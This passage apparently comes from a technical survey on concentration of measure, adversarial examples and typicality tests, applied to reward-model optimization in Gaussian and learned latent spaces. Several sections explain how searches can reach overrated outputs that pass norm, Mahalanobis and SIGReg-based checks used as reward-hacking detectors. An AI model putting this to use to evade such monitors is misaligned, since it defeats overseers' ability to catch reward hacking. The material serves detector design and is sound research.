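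At lower error rates, errors can lie closer to typical points than the geometry requires. If the first network's errors formed a half-space at an average distance of 0.18, they would cover about 3 in 100,000 points of the inner sphere. There would then have been nearly 300 errors among the 10 million test points, but there were none. At an error rate of one in 10 million, the theorem would allow an average distance of up to 0.23.

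The simpler network shows how errors can be extremely rare yet close to typical points. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid with 500 axes, and it classifies every point correctly only if the coefficient for each axis lies between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, it made no errors on 20 million test points, although most of its coefficients were outside this range. The paper's text gives 325 wrong coefficients and an estimated error rate of 10⁻²⁰, while a figure caption gives 394 and 10⁻¹¹. A random point has a similar weight on every axis, so the wrong coefficients average out, but a search can find errors by shifting the weight onto a few axes with wrong coefficients.

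With unlimited training data, the same network learned a perfect boundary. The theorem constrains where errors can be if there are any, but it doesn't imply that any exist.

Gilmer and colleagues also conclude that adversarial errors on this data have no feature that distinguishes them from other errors. A typical misclassified point is itself close to a correctly classified one, so an error found by search need not look different from one found by chance. If the same holds for reward models, a test on the latent vector can't recognize an error by its position relative to ordinary draws.

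### A bound that does not need errors

In *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) proved a related result that also covers classifiers with no errors. If a classifier assigns at most half of the sphere to some class, points with other labels make up at least half, and almost every point on the sphere is close to one of them. On a shell of radius √d, fewer than 1% of points are more than 3 away from the nearest one, measured along the surface. Most points in the class can therefore be moved a short distance to a point with a different label.

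This counts points spread evenly over the sphere, whereas the members of a class may cluster. The theorem allows for clustering through a constant V, the highest density of the class relative to the uniform distribution. On a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, a random member of the class is misclassified, or lies within ε of another label, with probability at least

1 − V·√(π/8)·exp(−(n−1)ε²/2).

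If a class is spread evenly over a thousandth of the shell of radius √d, V is 1,000, and 99% of its members are misclassified or lie within about 4.7 of a point the classifier labels differently. But if the class covers only a fraction e^(−d/2) of the shell, the distance in the theorem grows to about √d, the length of the vectors. Shafahi and colleagues prove a similar result for images with pixel values between 0 and 1, again provided that the density of the class has a moderate upper bound.

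They also show that a large number of dimensions does not by itself make images more vulnerable. Their example uses MNIST, a set of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. Replacing each pixel with a b-by-b block of identical pixels multiplies the dimension by b² and the length of every image by b. They prove that the change needed to fool every possible classifier also grows by a factor of b, so the images are no more vulnerable relative to their length. The inequalities become strong only when many directions vary independently.

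### Measurements on real images

Real images are much less concentrated than these theorems assume. Gilmer and colleagues found a half-space, along the direction in which MNIST images vary most, that contains 1% of the images and is 6.59 away from the average image. For an ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance to an error was only 1.3, so its errors were about five times closer than they had to be for this data.

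In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) turned this idea into a general method that searches a dataset for an error set of a given size with as few other images as possible nearby. The share of images in or near the set is the adversarial risk of a hypothetical classifier that makes exactly those errors. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images in ten classes, the lowest adversarial risk they found was 29.2%, compared with 53.0% for an existing classifier trained to be robust. On MNIST, the figures were much closer, at 8.3% and 10.7%. They concluded that concentration is not the only reason classifiers are vulnerable.

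Their method built error sets from balls and boxes. Prescott and colleagues used half-spaces instead and found error sets that were considerably more isolated. For an error set of about 5% of CIFAR-10 images, with each pixel value allowed to change by up to 8 out of 255, the adversarial risk was 6.3%, down from 18.1% under the earlier method, so concentration adds little more than one percentage point to the ordinary error rate. In one test on Gaussian data, where the exact answer is known, the half-space method came within 0.1 percentage points of it.

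A half-space may be an unrealistic set of errors for a classifier. Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, point out that the best half-space can lie among easily labeled images, far from the boundary between classes. They therefore consider only error sets whose images people disagree about how to label roughly as much as they do for images that real classifiers get wrong.

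Taking uncertain labels into account lowered the estimated limit on accuracy under attack from 90% to 82% for a CIFAR-10 classifier with an ordinary error rate of 8%. The best model at the time reached 66%, which is 34 percentage points short of perfect accuracy. Ordinary errors explain 8 of those points, concentration 2, and the uncertain labels another 8. The remaining 16 presumably come from the networks or their training.

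### Input dimension and random networks

In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) varied the resolution of the same images from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels. They trained 192 networks on photographs of seeds, photographs of food, and AI-generated images that the networks had to match to their generators. The mean squared change needed to fool the most robust network on 90% of images was smaller at the highest resolution than at the lowest, by a factor of about 6 for food and over 20 for AI-generated images.

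The mean squared change is an average over pixels, and the largest images have 39 times as many pixels as the smallest. The total length of the change therefore still grew by a factor of about 1.3 to 2.6, depending on the dataset, while the length of the images grew about sixfold. The length of the change would stay constant under a standard Gaussian, and it would grow as fast as the images for the enlarged MNIST digits. Real images fall between these two cases, but the measurements describe particular networks and don't establish a limit for every classifier.

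The same study estimated that the share of the space of possible images each class fills shrinks at least exponentially with dimension. This makes the density constant in Shafahi and colleagues' theorem so large that the theorem guarantees nothing. The estimate relied on tens of thousands of altered copies of a few hundred to a few thousand originals per class, so it probably understates each class's share. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the growing vulnerability comes from the geometry, the data or the networks.

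Some theorems avoid assumptions about the data by treating the network as random. In *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, Daniely (2025) fixes an input and draws the network's weights at random, from a distribution that rotation does not change. Rotating the input then has the same effect as drawing new weights. In one class of networks, half of all rotations give a positive output and half a negative one, so by isoperimetry a small rotation is usually enough to flip the sign.

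However, the constants in the bound are large. For a fully connected network, a guarantee that holds with 95% probability allows a change of 48% of the input's length at d = 512 and 4.2% at d = 65,536. For a convolutional network, d in the bound is only the number of channels at each position. The noise array of Stable Video Diffusion has four channels, far too few for the bound to be useful. The theorem also concerns random weights, which training changes.

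### Errors near an ordinary latent vector

The Gaussian inequality applies exactly when the latent vectors come from N(0, I), so these theorems no longer have the main weakness they have for real images. Let E contain the latent vectors whose outputs the proxy overrates by at least a chosen amount, and let a search move a distance of at most 3 from its starting vector. If E has a probability of 1%, at least 75% of starting vectors have a point of E within reach. If E has a probability of one in a million, at least 4% do. Limiting the distance from the start therefore does not keep a search away from errors, even ones that random sampling would rarely find.

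Such a limit restricts both the gain in reward and how much the error can grow. The error can be large near a vector that the proxy scores correctly only if the proxy or the true value changes steeply between the two points.

The inequality also applies to good outputs. If 1% of latent vectors produce outputs with a high true value, at least half of all draws lie within a distance of 2.33 of one of those vectors. Whether a search ends at a good output or an overrated one therefore depends on which the proxy scores higher and which the search can find.

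A nearby error can exist and still be hard to find. Suppose the errors form a half-space with a probability of 1% at d = 512. A step of length 2.33 in the right direction moves half of all draws into the half-space, but a step of the same length in a random direction raises the chance of an error only from 1% to 1.03%. Shafahi and colleagues note that finding nearby errors may be computationally hard, for example because the classifier is locally flat and has no useful gradient.

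Gradient searches often succeed in practice. On the concentric spheres, a gradient search found errors that 20 million random samples had missed. Daniely also cites proofs that gradient descent finds nearby sign changes in random fully connected networks, including one proof that a single step is enough.

But attacks on classifiers have an advantage over reward searches. The attacker usually knows the correct label and can increase the classifier's loss, which leads directly towards an error. A reward search increases the proxy's score, which also rises when the output really improves. It can also use only errors that overrate an output. In the experiments of Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, attacks restricted to a specific wrong label moved the images about 1.5 to 2 times as far, on average, as attacks where any wrong label counted. This suggests that needing a particular kind of error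 makes the search harder, but not by much.

All these distances assume the latent vectors vary equally in every direction. For a Gaussian with unequal spread, Prescott and colleagues prove a version of the inequality in which every distance is multiplied by the largest standard deviation. Suppose one of 512 directions has a standard deviation of 20 and the others have a standard deviation of 1. Typical vectors are then about 30 long, but an error set with 1% probability can be 47 away from half of all draws.

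## Learned latent distributions that are not Gaussian

A diffusion model's designers choose N(0, I) as its noise distribution. In most other latent spaces, a network computes the vectors from data, and training determines their distribution. Part of the geometry still applies, because vectors can concentrate in a thin shell without being exactly Gaussian.

### How far the shell extends

A distribution is isotropic if it has mean zero and its coordinates are uncorrelated with variance 1. It is log-concave if the logarithm of its density never curves upwards. Gaussian and exponential distributions are log-concave, as is the uniform distribution on any convex body. A log-concave density can't have two separate peaks, and its tails decay at least exponentially fast.

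Klartag and Lehec (2025), in *Thin-shell bounds via parallel coupling*, proved that every isotropic log-concave vector X in d dimensions satisfies

Var(‖X‖²) ≤ C·d,

where C is the same constant for all dimensions and all such distributions. This settled the thin-shell conjecture. The best possible constant is 8, as Chen and Klartag (2026) showed in *Digesting the proof of the sharp thin-shell inequality*, using a proof that GPT-5.6 Pro found. Independent exponential coordinates, shifted to have mean zero, reach this limit.

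| Isotropic distribution | Variance of squared norm | Standard deviation of squared norm at d = 512 | Standard deviation of norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform in a cube | 0.8·d | 20 | 0.45 |
| Gaussian | 2·d | 32 | 0.71 |
| Independent exponentials | 8·d | 64 | 1.4 |

The shell describes only the vector's norm. In 1995, Kannan, Lovász and Simonovits conjectured a similar result for every function of the vector with a finite Lipschitz constant L. *Presenting a proof of the Kannan-Lovász-Simonovits conjecture* (Bizeul, Klartag and Lehec, 2026) proves it, using an argument found mostly by ChatGPT. For isotropic log-concave vectors, the probability that such a function differs from its mean by t or more is at most 2·exp(−ct/L), where c is again a universal constant. Concurrent work, *A Dimension-Free Bound on the Poincaré Constant of Isotropic Log-Concave Measures* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan,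 2026), gives an explicit constant, which implies that the function's standard deviation is at most 5L in any dimension.

These tails are exponential, whereas the Gaussian bound has t² in the exponent, so strong optimization can push the reward further from its mean. If the reward is a single exponential coordinate, an outcome with k nats of pressure has a reward of k − 1. At 100 nats this is 99 standard deviations, compared with at most 14 for a linear reward on a Gaussian. The argument about nearby errors also applies, but the distance to an error set of probability μ can now grow like log(1/μ) instead of √log(1/μ).

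Learned latent distributions are seldom guaranteed to be log-concave. In *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020) knew of concentration results only for log-concave distributions and for stationary ergodic processes, which are random sequences whose statistics stay the same over time. They thought the distributions in many practical applications fit neither setting.

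### Unequal variances

Let Σ be the covariance matrix of a latent vector z with mean zero. Its eigenvalues are the variances along d perpendicular directions, and its trace, tr Σ, is their sum. If z is Gaussian, ‖z‖² has mean tr Σ and variance 2·tr(Σ²). Dividing the variance by the square of the mean gives 2/D, where

D = (tr Σ)² / tr(Σ²).

D is the effective dimension, the number of directions with equal variance that would give the squared norm the same relative variation. Many papers call it the participation ratio, which *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) traces to Bell and Dean in 1970. D equals d when all variances are equal and 1 when a single direction has all the variance.

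For log-concave vectors, the relative variance is at most 8/D. This follows from an inequality that Letwin (2026) proved in *The KLS constant is O(log^(1/4) n)* for all quadratic functions of an isotropic log-concave vector. So a log-concave distribution with unequal variances still has a thin shell when D is large.

D can be small even when d is large. Suppose that one of 512 directions has variance 512 and the others each have variance 1. Then tr Σ is 1,023, tr(Σ²) is 262,655 and D is 4.0. The squared norm has a standard deviation of 725 around a mean of 1,023, and ordinary draws have norms from about 21 to more than 50, so they don't form a thin shell to test against.

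How much this weakens a norm test depends on the direction in which the reward increases. Shifting a Gaussian by a distance a along a direction with variance λ takes a²/(2λ) nats, so raising the expected squared norm by two standard deviations takes 725/λ nats. That is 725 nats along any of the 511 ordinary directions, but only 1.4 nats along the dominant one. When all variances are equal, the same increase takes 32 nats in any direction.

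D can't distinguish these cases, because it depends only on the eigenvalues. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) makes this criticism of IsoScore*, a measure of unequal spread that depends on the same ratio. Two distributions with the same eigenvalues get the same score, even if their variance is greatest in different directions.

Another common measure, the effective rank, is the exponential of the entropy of the variance shares. In the example it is 45, more than ten times D. *Representation Collapse in Sequential Post-Training of Large Language Models* (2026) reports both measures because the effective rank responds to the many small variances, while D emphasizes the few large ones. An effective rank from one paper is therefore not comparable to a participation ratio from another.

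### Random scale and clusters

A large effective dimension doesn't guarantee a shell either. Suppose each latent vector is s·g, where g comes from N(0, I) in 512 dimensions and the scale s is uniform between 0.5 and 1.5. All directions have the same variance, so the effective dimension D is 512. But the standard deviation of the squared norm is 54% of its mean, compared with 6% for a Gaussian.

Here the norm measures s almost exactly and provides no evidence about anything else. A vector with s = 0.5 has a norm of about 11.3, but norms up to 33.9 are ordinary, so a search could move the vector 32 units in a perpendicular direction, 64 times the spread of vectors with that scale, before its norm became unusual.

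Clusters cause a different problem. Mahalanobis distance corrects for unequal variances by measuring how far a vector is from the mean in units of the spread in each direction, but it can miss unusual vectors that lie between clusters. Suppose half of the latent vectors form a cluster centred at 20u and the other half form a cluster centred at −20u, where u is a unit vector and each cluster has variance 1 in every direction. The overall mean is the origin, and the overall variance along u is 401. A vector at the origin therefore has a Mahalanobis distance of 0, compared with about 1 for a vector at either cluster centre, even though the origin is 20 within-cluster standard deviations from both centres.

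At d = 512, cluster members have an average squared Mahalanobis distance of 512 from the overall mean. For a point midway between the clusters, with no component along u and ordinary values in the other directions, the squared distance is about 511. This distance doesn't distinguish the point from a member, even though the probability of drawing a vector whose component along u is between −1 and 1 is about 10⁻⁸⁰. A decoder trained on these vectors has never been trained on an input from the gap.

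The isoperimetric inequality also fails for clustered distributions, though this doesn't always hurt the tester. If one cluster contains 1% of the vectors and the proxy is wrong only there, nearly all other vectors are more than 30 away from the nearest error. Under N(0, I), if the proxy were wrong on 1% of vectors, at least half of all vectors would be within 2.33 of an error.

### The gap between a prior and an encoder

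A variational autoencoder (VAE) has an encoder, which turns each input x into a distribution q(z|x) over latent vectors, and a decoder, which is trained to reconstruct x from a vector drawn from q(z|x). A training penalty pulls each q(z|x) towards a fixed prior p(z), usually N(0, I). Users generate new outputs by decoding vectors drawn from the prior, but the decoder is trained only on vectors from the encoder. The overall distribution of those training vectors, q(z), is the average of q(z|x) over all inputs and may differ from the prior.

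The penalty is the average KL divergence of q(z|x) from p(z). Writing log(q(z|x)/p(z)) as log(q(z|x)/q(z)) + log(q(z)/p(z)) and averaging splits it into two parts:

average penalty = I(x; z) + KL(q(z)‖p(z)).

I(x; z) is the mutual information, the number of nats of information that a latent vector contains about its input. The other part is the mismatch with the prior. *Var-JEPA* (2026) credits this identity to Hoffman and Johnson and uses it to compare VAEs with other ways of learning representations.

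With 50,000 training images, the mutual information is at most log 50,000, or 10.8 nats. If the penalty averages 30 nats per image, the mismatch on the training set is therefore at least 19.2 nats. The encoder's vectors are then concentrated in regions where the prior has little probability, and much of the prior's typical set may contain none of them.

q(z) can have holes even when its mismatch with the prior is small. If q(z) equals the prior except that it leaves out a region with prior probability h, the mismatch is −log(1 − h). A hole with 1% of the prior's probability gives a mismatch of 0.01 nats, and one with half of it gives only 0.69 nats, so filling either would reduce the training loss very little. In molecule generators, latent vectors from such holes can decode to invalid molecules.

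A hole can lie on the shell, where a norm test cannot detect it. A typicality test in a VAE's latent space assumes the model has mapped its data accurately onto the prior. Wang and colleagues think this may be much harder than generating plausible-looking images.

### Layers that fix the norm

Many networks include normalization layers, which rescale activations to keep them in a stable range. Root-mean-square (RMS) normalization divides a vector by the root mean square of its coordinates, so every output has a squared norm of exactly d. All of these output vectors therefore pass a norm test, however far a search has moved them.

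Vectors with a fixed norm of √d can differ only in direction. The trace of their covariance, tr Σ, and the squared length of their mean add up to d, so the average cosine between two independent vectors is 1 − tr Σ/d. *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (2026) points out that its measure of similarity between batches is therefore equivalent to the trace of the covariance. If the average cosine is 0.9, the vectors occupy a narrow region on one side of the sphere. A vector on the opposite side has the same norm but a very different direction.

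The network usually multiplies each normalized coordinate by a learned weight. The norm then varies again, but only because the direction does.

### Activations in language models

Language-model activations depart from a Gaussian in several of these ways at once. A transformer has a vector for each token (a word or part of a word), and every layer adds its output to that vector. These vectors make up the residual stream.

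*Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest activations in 24 open models run on 5,000 texts, about 19.5 million tokens. By an established criterion, an activation is massive if its size is above 100 and more than 1,000 times the median size in the same token's vector. Massive activations occur in 20 of the 24 models. The table shows three of these models and two that have none.

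| Model | Largest activation | Median size in the same vector | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 696,320 | 31.2 | 22,000 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 43,008 | 5.94 | 7,200 |
| Qwen3-8B | 17,664 | 3.14 | 5,600 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7,968 | 13.9 | 570 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 956 | 3.42 | 280 |

One such coordinate can account for nearly all of a vector's norm. If the vector from Qwen3-8B has 4,096 coordinates and all but the largest are roughly normal, the largest accounts for 99.97% of the squared norm. A search could then multiply every other coordinate by ten and raise the norm by only about 1.4%.

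The maximum depends on more than model size. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, had maximums 14 to 23 times lower than those of ordinary models of similar size. A norm threshold calibrated on one model is therefore unlikely to work on another.

#### Where the large norms come from

Much of the effect comes from the first token. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo et al., 2025) measures this token's norm at every layer of six models. The norm typically jumps by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 within the first few layers, stays high through the middle of the network, and falls back towards those of the other tokens near the end. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces the jump in Qwen3-4B to one layer, after which the residual stream carries the large vector forward.

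This one token can also dominate the variance spectrum. Let M be its squared norm and R the sum of the squared norms of the other tokens in the text. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove that a single direction accounts for at least M/(M + R) of the total squared norm. In a text of 1,000 tokens whose first vector is 1,000 times as long as each of the others, that share is at least 99.9%. The effective dimension, computed without subtracting the mean, is then barely above 1.

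They also tested the cause by removing the feed-forward block's contribution to the first token in the first layer of LLaMA3 8B. The first token's norm then stayed within a factor of two of the other tokens' norms, and the spectrum no longer collapsed onto one direction. A low effective dimension in the middle layers can therefore result from one unusual token and reveal little about the rest. A tester should at least calibrate the first token separately.

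Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, found that in all six models they examined, a single input channel of one feed-forward block controls whether massive activations appear. When the channel's value rises above or falls below a threshold, depending on the model, the block's output becomes enormous. A search that edits activations could therefore change later norms by orders of magnitude by changing one coordinate. Any Lipschitz constant that holds across this threshold must be very large.

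Some directions in a transformer's activation space barely affect its output. *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (2026) perturbed activations by equal distances in different directions and measured the KL divergence between the original and changed predictions. At almost every layer, perturbations in the sensitive directions changed the predictions orders of magnitude more than those in the insensitive ones. The effective number of sensitive directions grew with depth but stayed far below the full dimension. Euclidean distance is therefore a poor guide to how much a change in activations affects the output. Equalizing the variances wouldn't necessarily correct this, because sensitivity and variance are different properties.

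### Whitening and separate covariances

Whitening subtracts the mean and multiplies by Σ^(−1/2), which gives every direction variance 1. The norm of the whitened vector is the Mahalanobis distance, which some reward-hacking detectors compute on reward-model activations. Linear maps preserve log-concavity, so the thin-shell theorem holds in full for a whitened log-concave distribution. For the Gaussian with one dominant direction, whitening lowers the limit for the 511 ordinary directions from 725 nats back to 32.

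Estimating Σ takes many samples. With N samples from an isotropic Gaussian, the effective dimension of the estimated covariance is about d/(1 + d/N), so 256 samples in 64 dimensions give about 51. If N is less than d, the estimate has no inverse. Even at d = 512 and N = 1,024, new draws have an average squared Mahalanobis distance of about 1,030, compared with 512 for the samples used to estimate Σ, so a threshold set on those samples would flag almost every ordinary vector.

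Whitening can't correct for a random scale, because the covariance in that example is already a multiple of the identity. Whitening also fails if the latent vectors lie on a thin curved set. For example, let t be a uniformly random angle, and let the 512 coordinates of z be √2·cos(kt) and √2·sin(kt) for k = 1, 2, …, 256. These coordinates are uncorrelated with variance 1, so the effective dimension is 512, and every vector has norm exactly √512. But the vectors form a closed curve, so their intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on the curve, is 1, and nearly all of the shell is empty. A test based on the mean, the covariance and the norm would accept any point on the shell.

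When the latents form clusters, the natural remedy is to estimate a mean and covariance for each cluster and use the smallest Mahalanobis distance. In the example with two clusters, the midpoint then has a squared distance of about 911 from either centre, which is 12 standard deviations above the average for cluster members. If each cluster is Gaussian, its members again lie near a shell, and the same detection limits apply within it. This doesn't restore a bound on how much the reward can differ between clusters, and it requires enough samples from each cluster to estimate its covariance.

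### Training towards a sphere or a Gaussian

Designers can train the encoder to produce a convenient distribution instead of correcting a learned one afterwards. Much of this work concerns joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which learn to predict the latent vector of one view of an input, such as a crop of an image, from the latent vector of another view. Without a constraint, the encoder can solve this task by giving every input the same vector, a failure called collapse.

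Balestriero and LeCun (2025), in *LeJEPA*, argue that the best target distribution is an isotropic Gaussian. If the variances are unequal, a regularized linear predictor has a larger bias on at least one later task than it would with equal variances. For two kinds of nonlinear predictor, they find that the isotropic Gaussian gives the smallest bias. This argument concerns the worst case over all possible tasks. *Beyond Isotropy in JEPAs* (2026) objects that treating all directions alike can be a poor fit for data with known structure.

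LeJEPA trains its latent distribution toward N(0, I) with a penalty called SIGReg. SIGReg projects a batch of latent vectors onto random directions, compares each set of projections with a standard normal distribution, and averages the discrepancies. By the Cramér–Wold theorem, a distribution whose projections are standard normal in every direction must be N(0, I). If the latent distribution were exactly N(0, I), every guarantee that depends only on that distribution would hold again, including the detection limits and the isoperimetric inequality.

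With finitely many directions, the guarantee is much weaker. When the match is exact along M random directions in K dimensions, Balestriero and LeCun bound the average error over random directions by a quantity proportional to M^(−2α/(K−1)), where α measures how smooth the distribution is. At K = 512 and α = 10, matching 1,000 directions instead of one lowers the bound by only 24%. Balestriero and LeCun expect α to be large in practice. They also draw new directions at every training step, which worked much better than keeping a fixed set.

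#### What the penalty misses

Batch size matters more than the number of directions for detecting that vectors are confined to a subspace. Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, confined batches of 256 vectors in 64 dimensions to a subspace and optimized them to make the SIGReg penalty small. A standard test based on the penalty accepted every batch confined to 48 dimensions and 90% of those confined to 32. Adding directions didn't help, but with 1,024 vectors per batch the test rejected the batches confined to 48 dimensions.

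Their explanation compares two sources of variation. If the average variance is 1, the variance of the projections differs between random directions with a variance of

2·(d/D − 1)/(d + 2).

Sampling noise in a batch of N vectors contributes about 2/N, or 0.008 at N = 256. At d = 512, a Gaussian confined to half of the dimensions gives 0.004 for the first and 0.008 for the second, so the noise hides the collapse.

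Trained encoders show the same weakness. On a small image dataset, the effective dimension of LeJEPA's 64-dimensional vectors was 22.6 after 40 passes through the data and 40.0 after 200. The norm also depended on the direction, which it does not under N(0, I), and ambiguous images got shorter vectors. Das and Chaudhari show that shortening the vectors of images whose views disagree reduces the loss on the prediction task itself.

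The replacement penalty matches the distribution of norms and the distribution of angles between vectors but allows norm and direction to depend on each other. If both matches are exact, the vectors again concentrate in the shell, and every variance lies within 2/√d of 1. An early version reached 81.0% accuracy on a 100-class image task, compared with 78.9% for SIGReg. Adding a penalty for dependence between norm and direction lowered the accuracy to 80.0%, so enforcing full Gaussianity seems to reduce accuracy here.

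A threshold on the norm, which flagged unusually short vectors, then separated galaxies, chest X-rays and retina scans from ordinary photographs with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The test missed mild blur and changes in contrast. It also flags only short vectors, whereas a search along a linear reward tends to lengthen them.

Other successors change the target distribution. *SPHERE-JEPA* (2026) rescales every vector to the same length and aims for a uniform distribution on the sphere. If training succeeds, the formulas for spherical caps and the isoperimetric inequality on the sphere apply again. However, the norm can no longer be used as a test, and the maximum of a linear reward is still √d standard deviations above the mean. *UR-JEPA* (2026) aims for a distribution with a chosen lower intrinsic dimension, on the grounds that SIGReg spreads vectors over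 all dimensions regardless of the data. This may describe the data better, but the earlier guarantees assume a full-dimensional Gaussian.

#### Averages and optimized points

SIGReg averages its test over random directions, but an optimizer can push along a single reward direction w. At d = 512, the probability that a random direction has a cosine of at least 0.5 with w is e⁻⁷⁷, so training will almost certainly never test a direction that close to w, even if it keeps drawing new ones.

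Suppose w·z is always exactly 1 or −1, while the components perpendicular to w are independent standard normals. This distribution is isotropic but far from Gaussian along w. Its projection onto a random direction is still almost perfectly normal. That projection's excess kurtosis (zero for a normal distribution) is typically about −0.00002, while sampling noise in a batch of 256 vectors is about 0.3, so the penalty can't reveal the defect. A search that raises w·z from 1 to 5 moves the vector to a region the encoder never uses, but the squared norm rises by only 24, less than one standard deviation.

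## Experiments with typicality tests on generative models

We can test whether an input looks like a typical sample from a trained model even when the latent space isn't Gaussian. Researchers built most of these tests to detect unfamiliar inputs, such as kinds of pictures that weren't in the training data. They turned to typicality after the simpler method of flagging low-density inputs unexpectedly failed.

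### Higher likelihood for unfamiliar images

A normalizing flow is an invertible network f that turns an image x into a latent vector z of the same length. Its density for an image, usually called the likelihood, has an exact formula:

log p(x) = log p(z) + log|det Df(x)|.

Here p(z) is the density of N(0, I), and the last term, the volume term, measures how much f expands small volumes near x. Training raises the likelihood of the training images, so other images should end up with lower likelihoods.

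Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found the opposite in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*. They trained Glow, a normalizing flow, on CIFAR-10 photographs of animals and vehicles, then tested it on SVHN photographs of house numbers. New CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.46 bits per pixel value and house numbers averaged 2.39, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. Each image has 3,072 pixel values, so the average log-likelihood was about 2,290 nats higher for house numbers than for new CIFAR-10 images.

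The whole distribution of SVHN likelihoods lay higher than that of CIFAR-10, so the effect did not come from a few extreme images. Variational autoencoders and PixelCNN, a model that predicts an image one pixel at a time, behaved the same way. However, a flow trained on SVHN's house numbers gave CIFAR-10 images a lower likelihood. The CIFAR-10 model never generated anything that looked like a house number.

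A Gaussian can reproduce this pattern. Suppose ordinary images follow N(0, I) in 3,072 dimensions, and unfamiliar ones have a standard deviation of 0.8 in every direction. The unfamiliar images lie closer to the origin, so their average log density is 553 nats higher. But their norm is about 44, compared with 55 for ordinary images, so a norm test would detect nearly all of them.

### A typicality test for batches

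Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed that real models behave like this Gaussian, with house numbers in a region of high density outside the typical set. Their test takes a batch of M images and works with any model whose likelihood a program can compute or closely approximate:

1. Average −log p(x) over the training images. The result, H, serves as an estimate of the model's entropy.
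2. Draw 50 batches of M images, with replacement, from ordinary images held out of training. For each batch, average −log p(x) and take the distance of that average from H.
3. Set the threshold at the 99th percentile of the 50 distances, which is close to the largest one.
4. Compute the same distance for the new batch, and flag the batch if it exceeds the threshold.

For a standard Gaussian model, this is a norm test that flags short vectors as well as long ones.

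The first step departs from the theory, which calls for averaging over the model's own samples instead of training images. The average over training images measures how surprising the data are under the model, which equals the model's entropy only if the model is perfect. But averaging over samples usually worked no better and sometimes much worse. With a Glow model trained on FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing), the test using samples detected no batches of NotMNIST (pictures of letters), even with 25 images per batch, while the test using training images detected all of them. So in practice, the test compares a batch with the training data more than with the model's typical set.

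The table gives the share of unfamiliar batches that the test detected with Glow. The last column gives the same share for a test that uses only the norms of the latent vectors. False alarm rates were at most 4%.

| Training images | Unfamiliar images | Batches of 2 | Batches of 10 | Batches of 25 | Latent norm only, batches of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
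| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% | 35% |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 64% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet | SVHN | 78% | 100% | 100% | 16% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% | 57% |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 14% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 8% | 69% | 100% | 100% |

Larger batches of unfamiliar images are easier to detect, just as pooling helps with latent vectors. But if half of the images in a batch are ordinary, the shift in the average halves, and detection takes about four times as many images. A standard t-test on the same log-likelihoods performed almost identically, so the bootstrap threshold adds little.

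The latent norm test gave erratic results, perhaps partly because it ignores the volume term. In the 2018 experiments, the latent vectors of house numbers had slightly lower densities than those of CIFAR-10 images, which means they were somewhat too long, and the high likelihood of house numbers came from the volume term. But when Nalisnick and colleagues trained a flow whose volume term is the same for every image, house numbers still got the higher likelihood, so their latent vectors in that flow must be too short. Whether an unfamiliar image falls inside or outside the shell therefore depends on the flow's architecture.

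#### Where the batch test failed

The typicality test sometimes failed completely. With a PixelCNN trained on FashionMNIST, it flagged about 1% of NotMNIST batches at every batch size, because the two datasets had nearly the same distribution of likelihoods. A test based on the gradients of the likelihood caught all of these batches at a batch size of 10, so the model contained information that could distinguish the datasets. But the gradient test caught only 27% of MNIST batches of that size, while the typicality test caught all of them.

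With Glow trained on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, the average likelihood of CIFAR-10 images was closer to the training average than that of new faces. Increasing the batch size can't fix this, because it only makes the estimate of the average more precise.

The test also flagged only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches under a CIFAR-10 model, even with 150 images per batch. Both datasets come from the same larger collection of small photographs, so their pixel statistics are very similar. Nalisnick and colleagues attribute the low rate to CIFAR-10 being a subset of CIFAR-100, which is incorrect.

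### Testing single images for leftover correlation

A monitor often has to judge one input at a time. A latent norm test can do this only if the model maps ordinary images to truly independent coordinates, and Wang and colleagues consider this requirement unreasonable for long sequences.

The test checks only whether a sequence is white noise, meaning that its entries have variance 1 and are uncorrelated, even if they depend on each other in more complicated ways. To get such a sequence from an image, a model predicts each pixel value from the earlier ones. The test then subtracts the prediction from the actual value and divides by the typical size of the error. If the predictions are the true conditional averages, the errors on ordinary images are uncorrelated. The model therefore has to get only these averages right, which is easier than getting the whole density right.

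The test then looks for leftover correlation, using the Box–Pierce statistic:

Q = d · (ρ₁² + ρ₂² + … + ρ_L²),

where ρ_l is the measured correlation between entries l places apart. If the errors are independent and Gaussian, Q averages about L. A true correlation of ρ at any one distance adds about dρ². For images, Wang and colleagues keep only the distances that link a pixel with those directly below it, up to 12 rows down. At d = 3,072, a single correlation of 0.1 then adds 31 to a statistic that normally averages 12 with a standard deviation of about 5.

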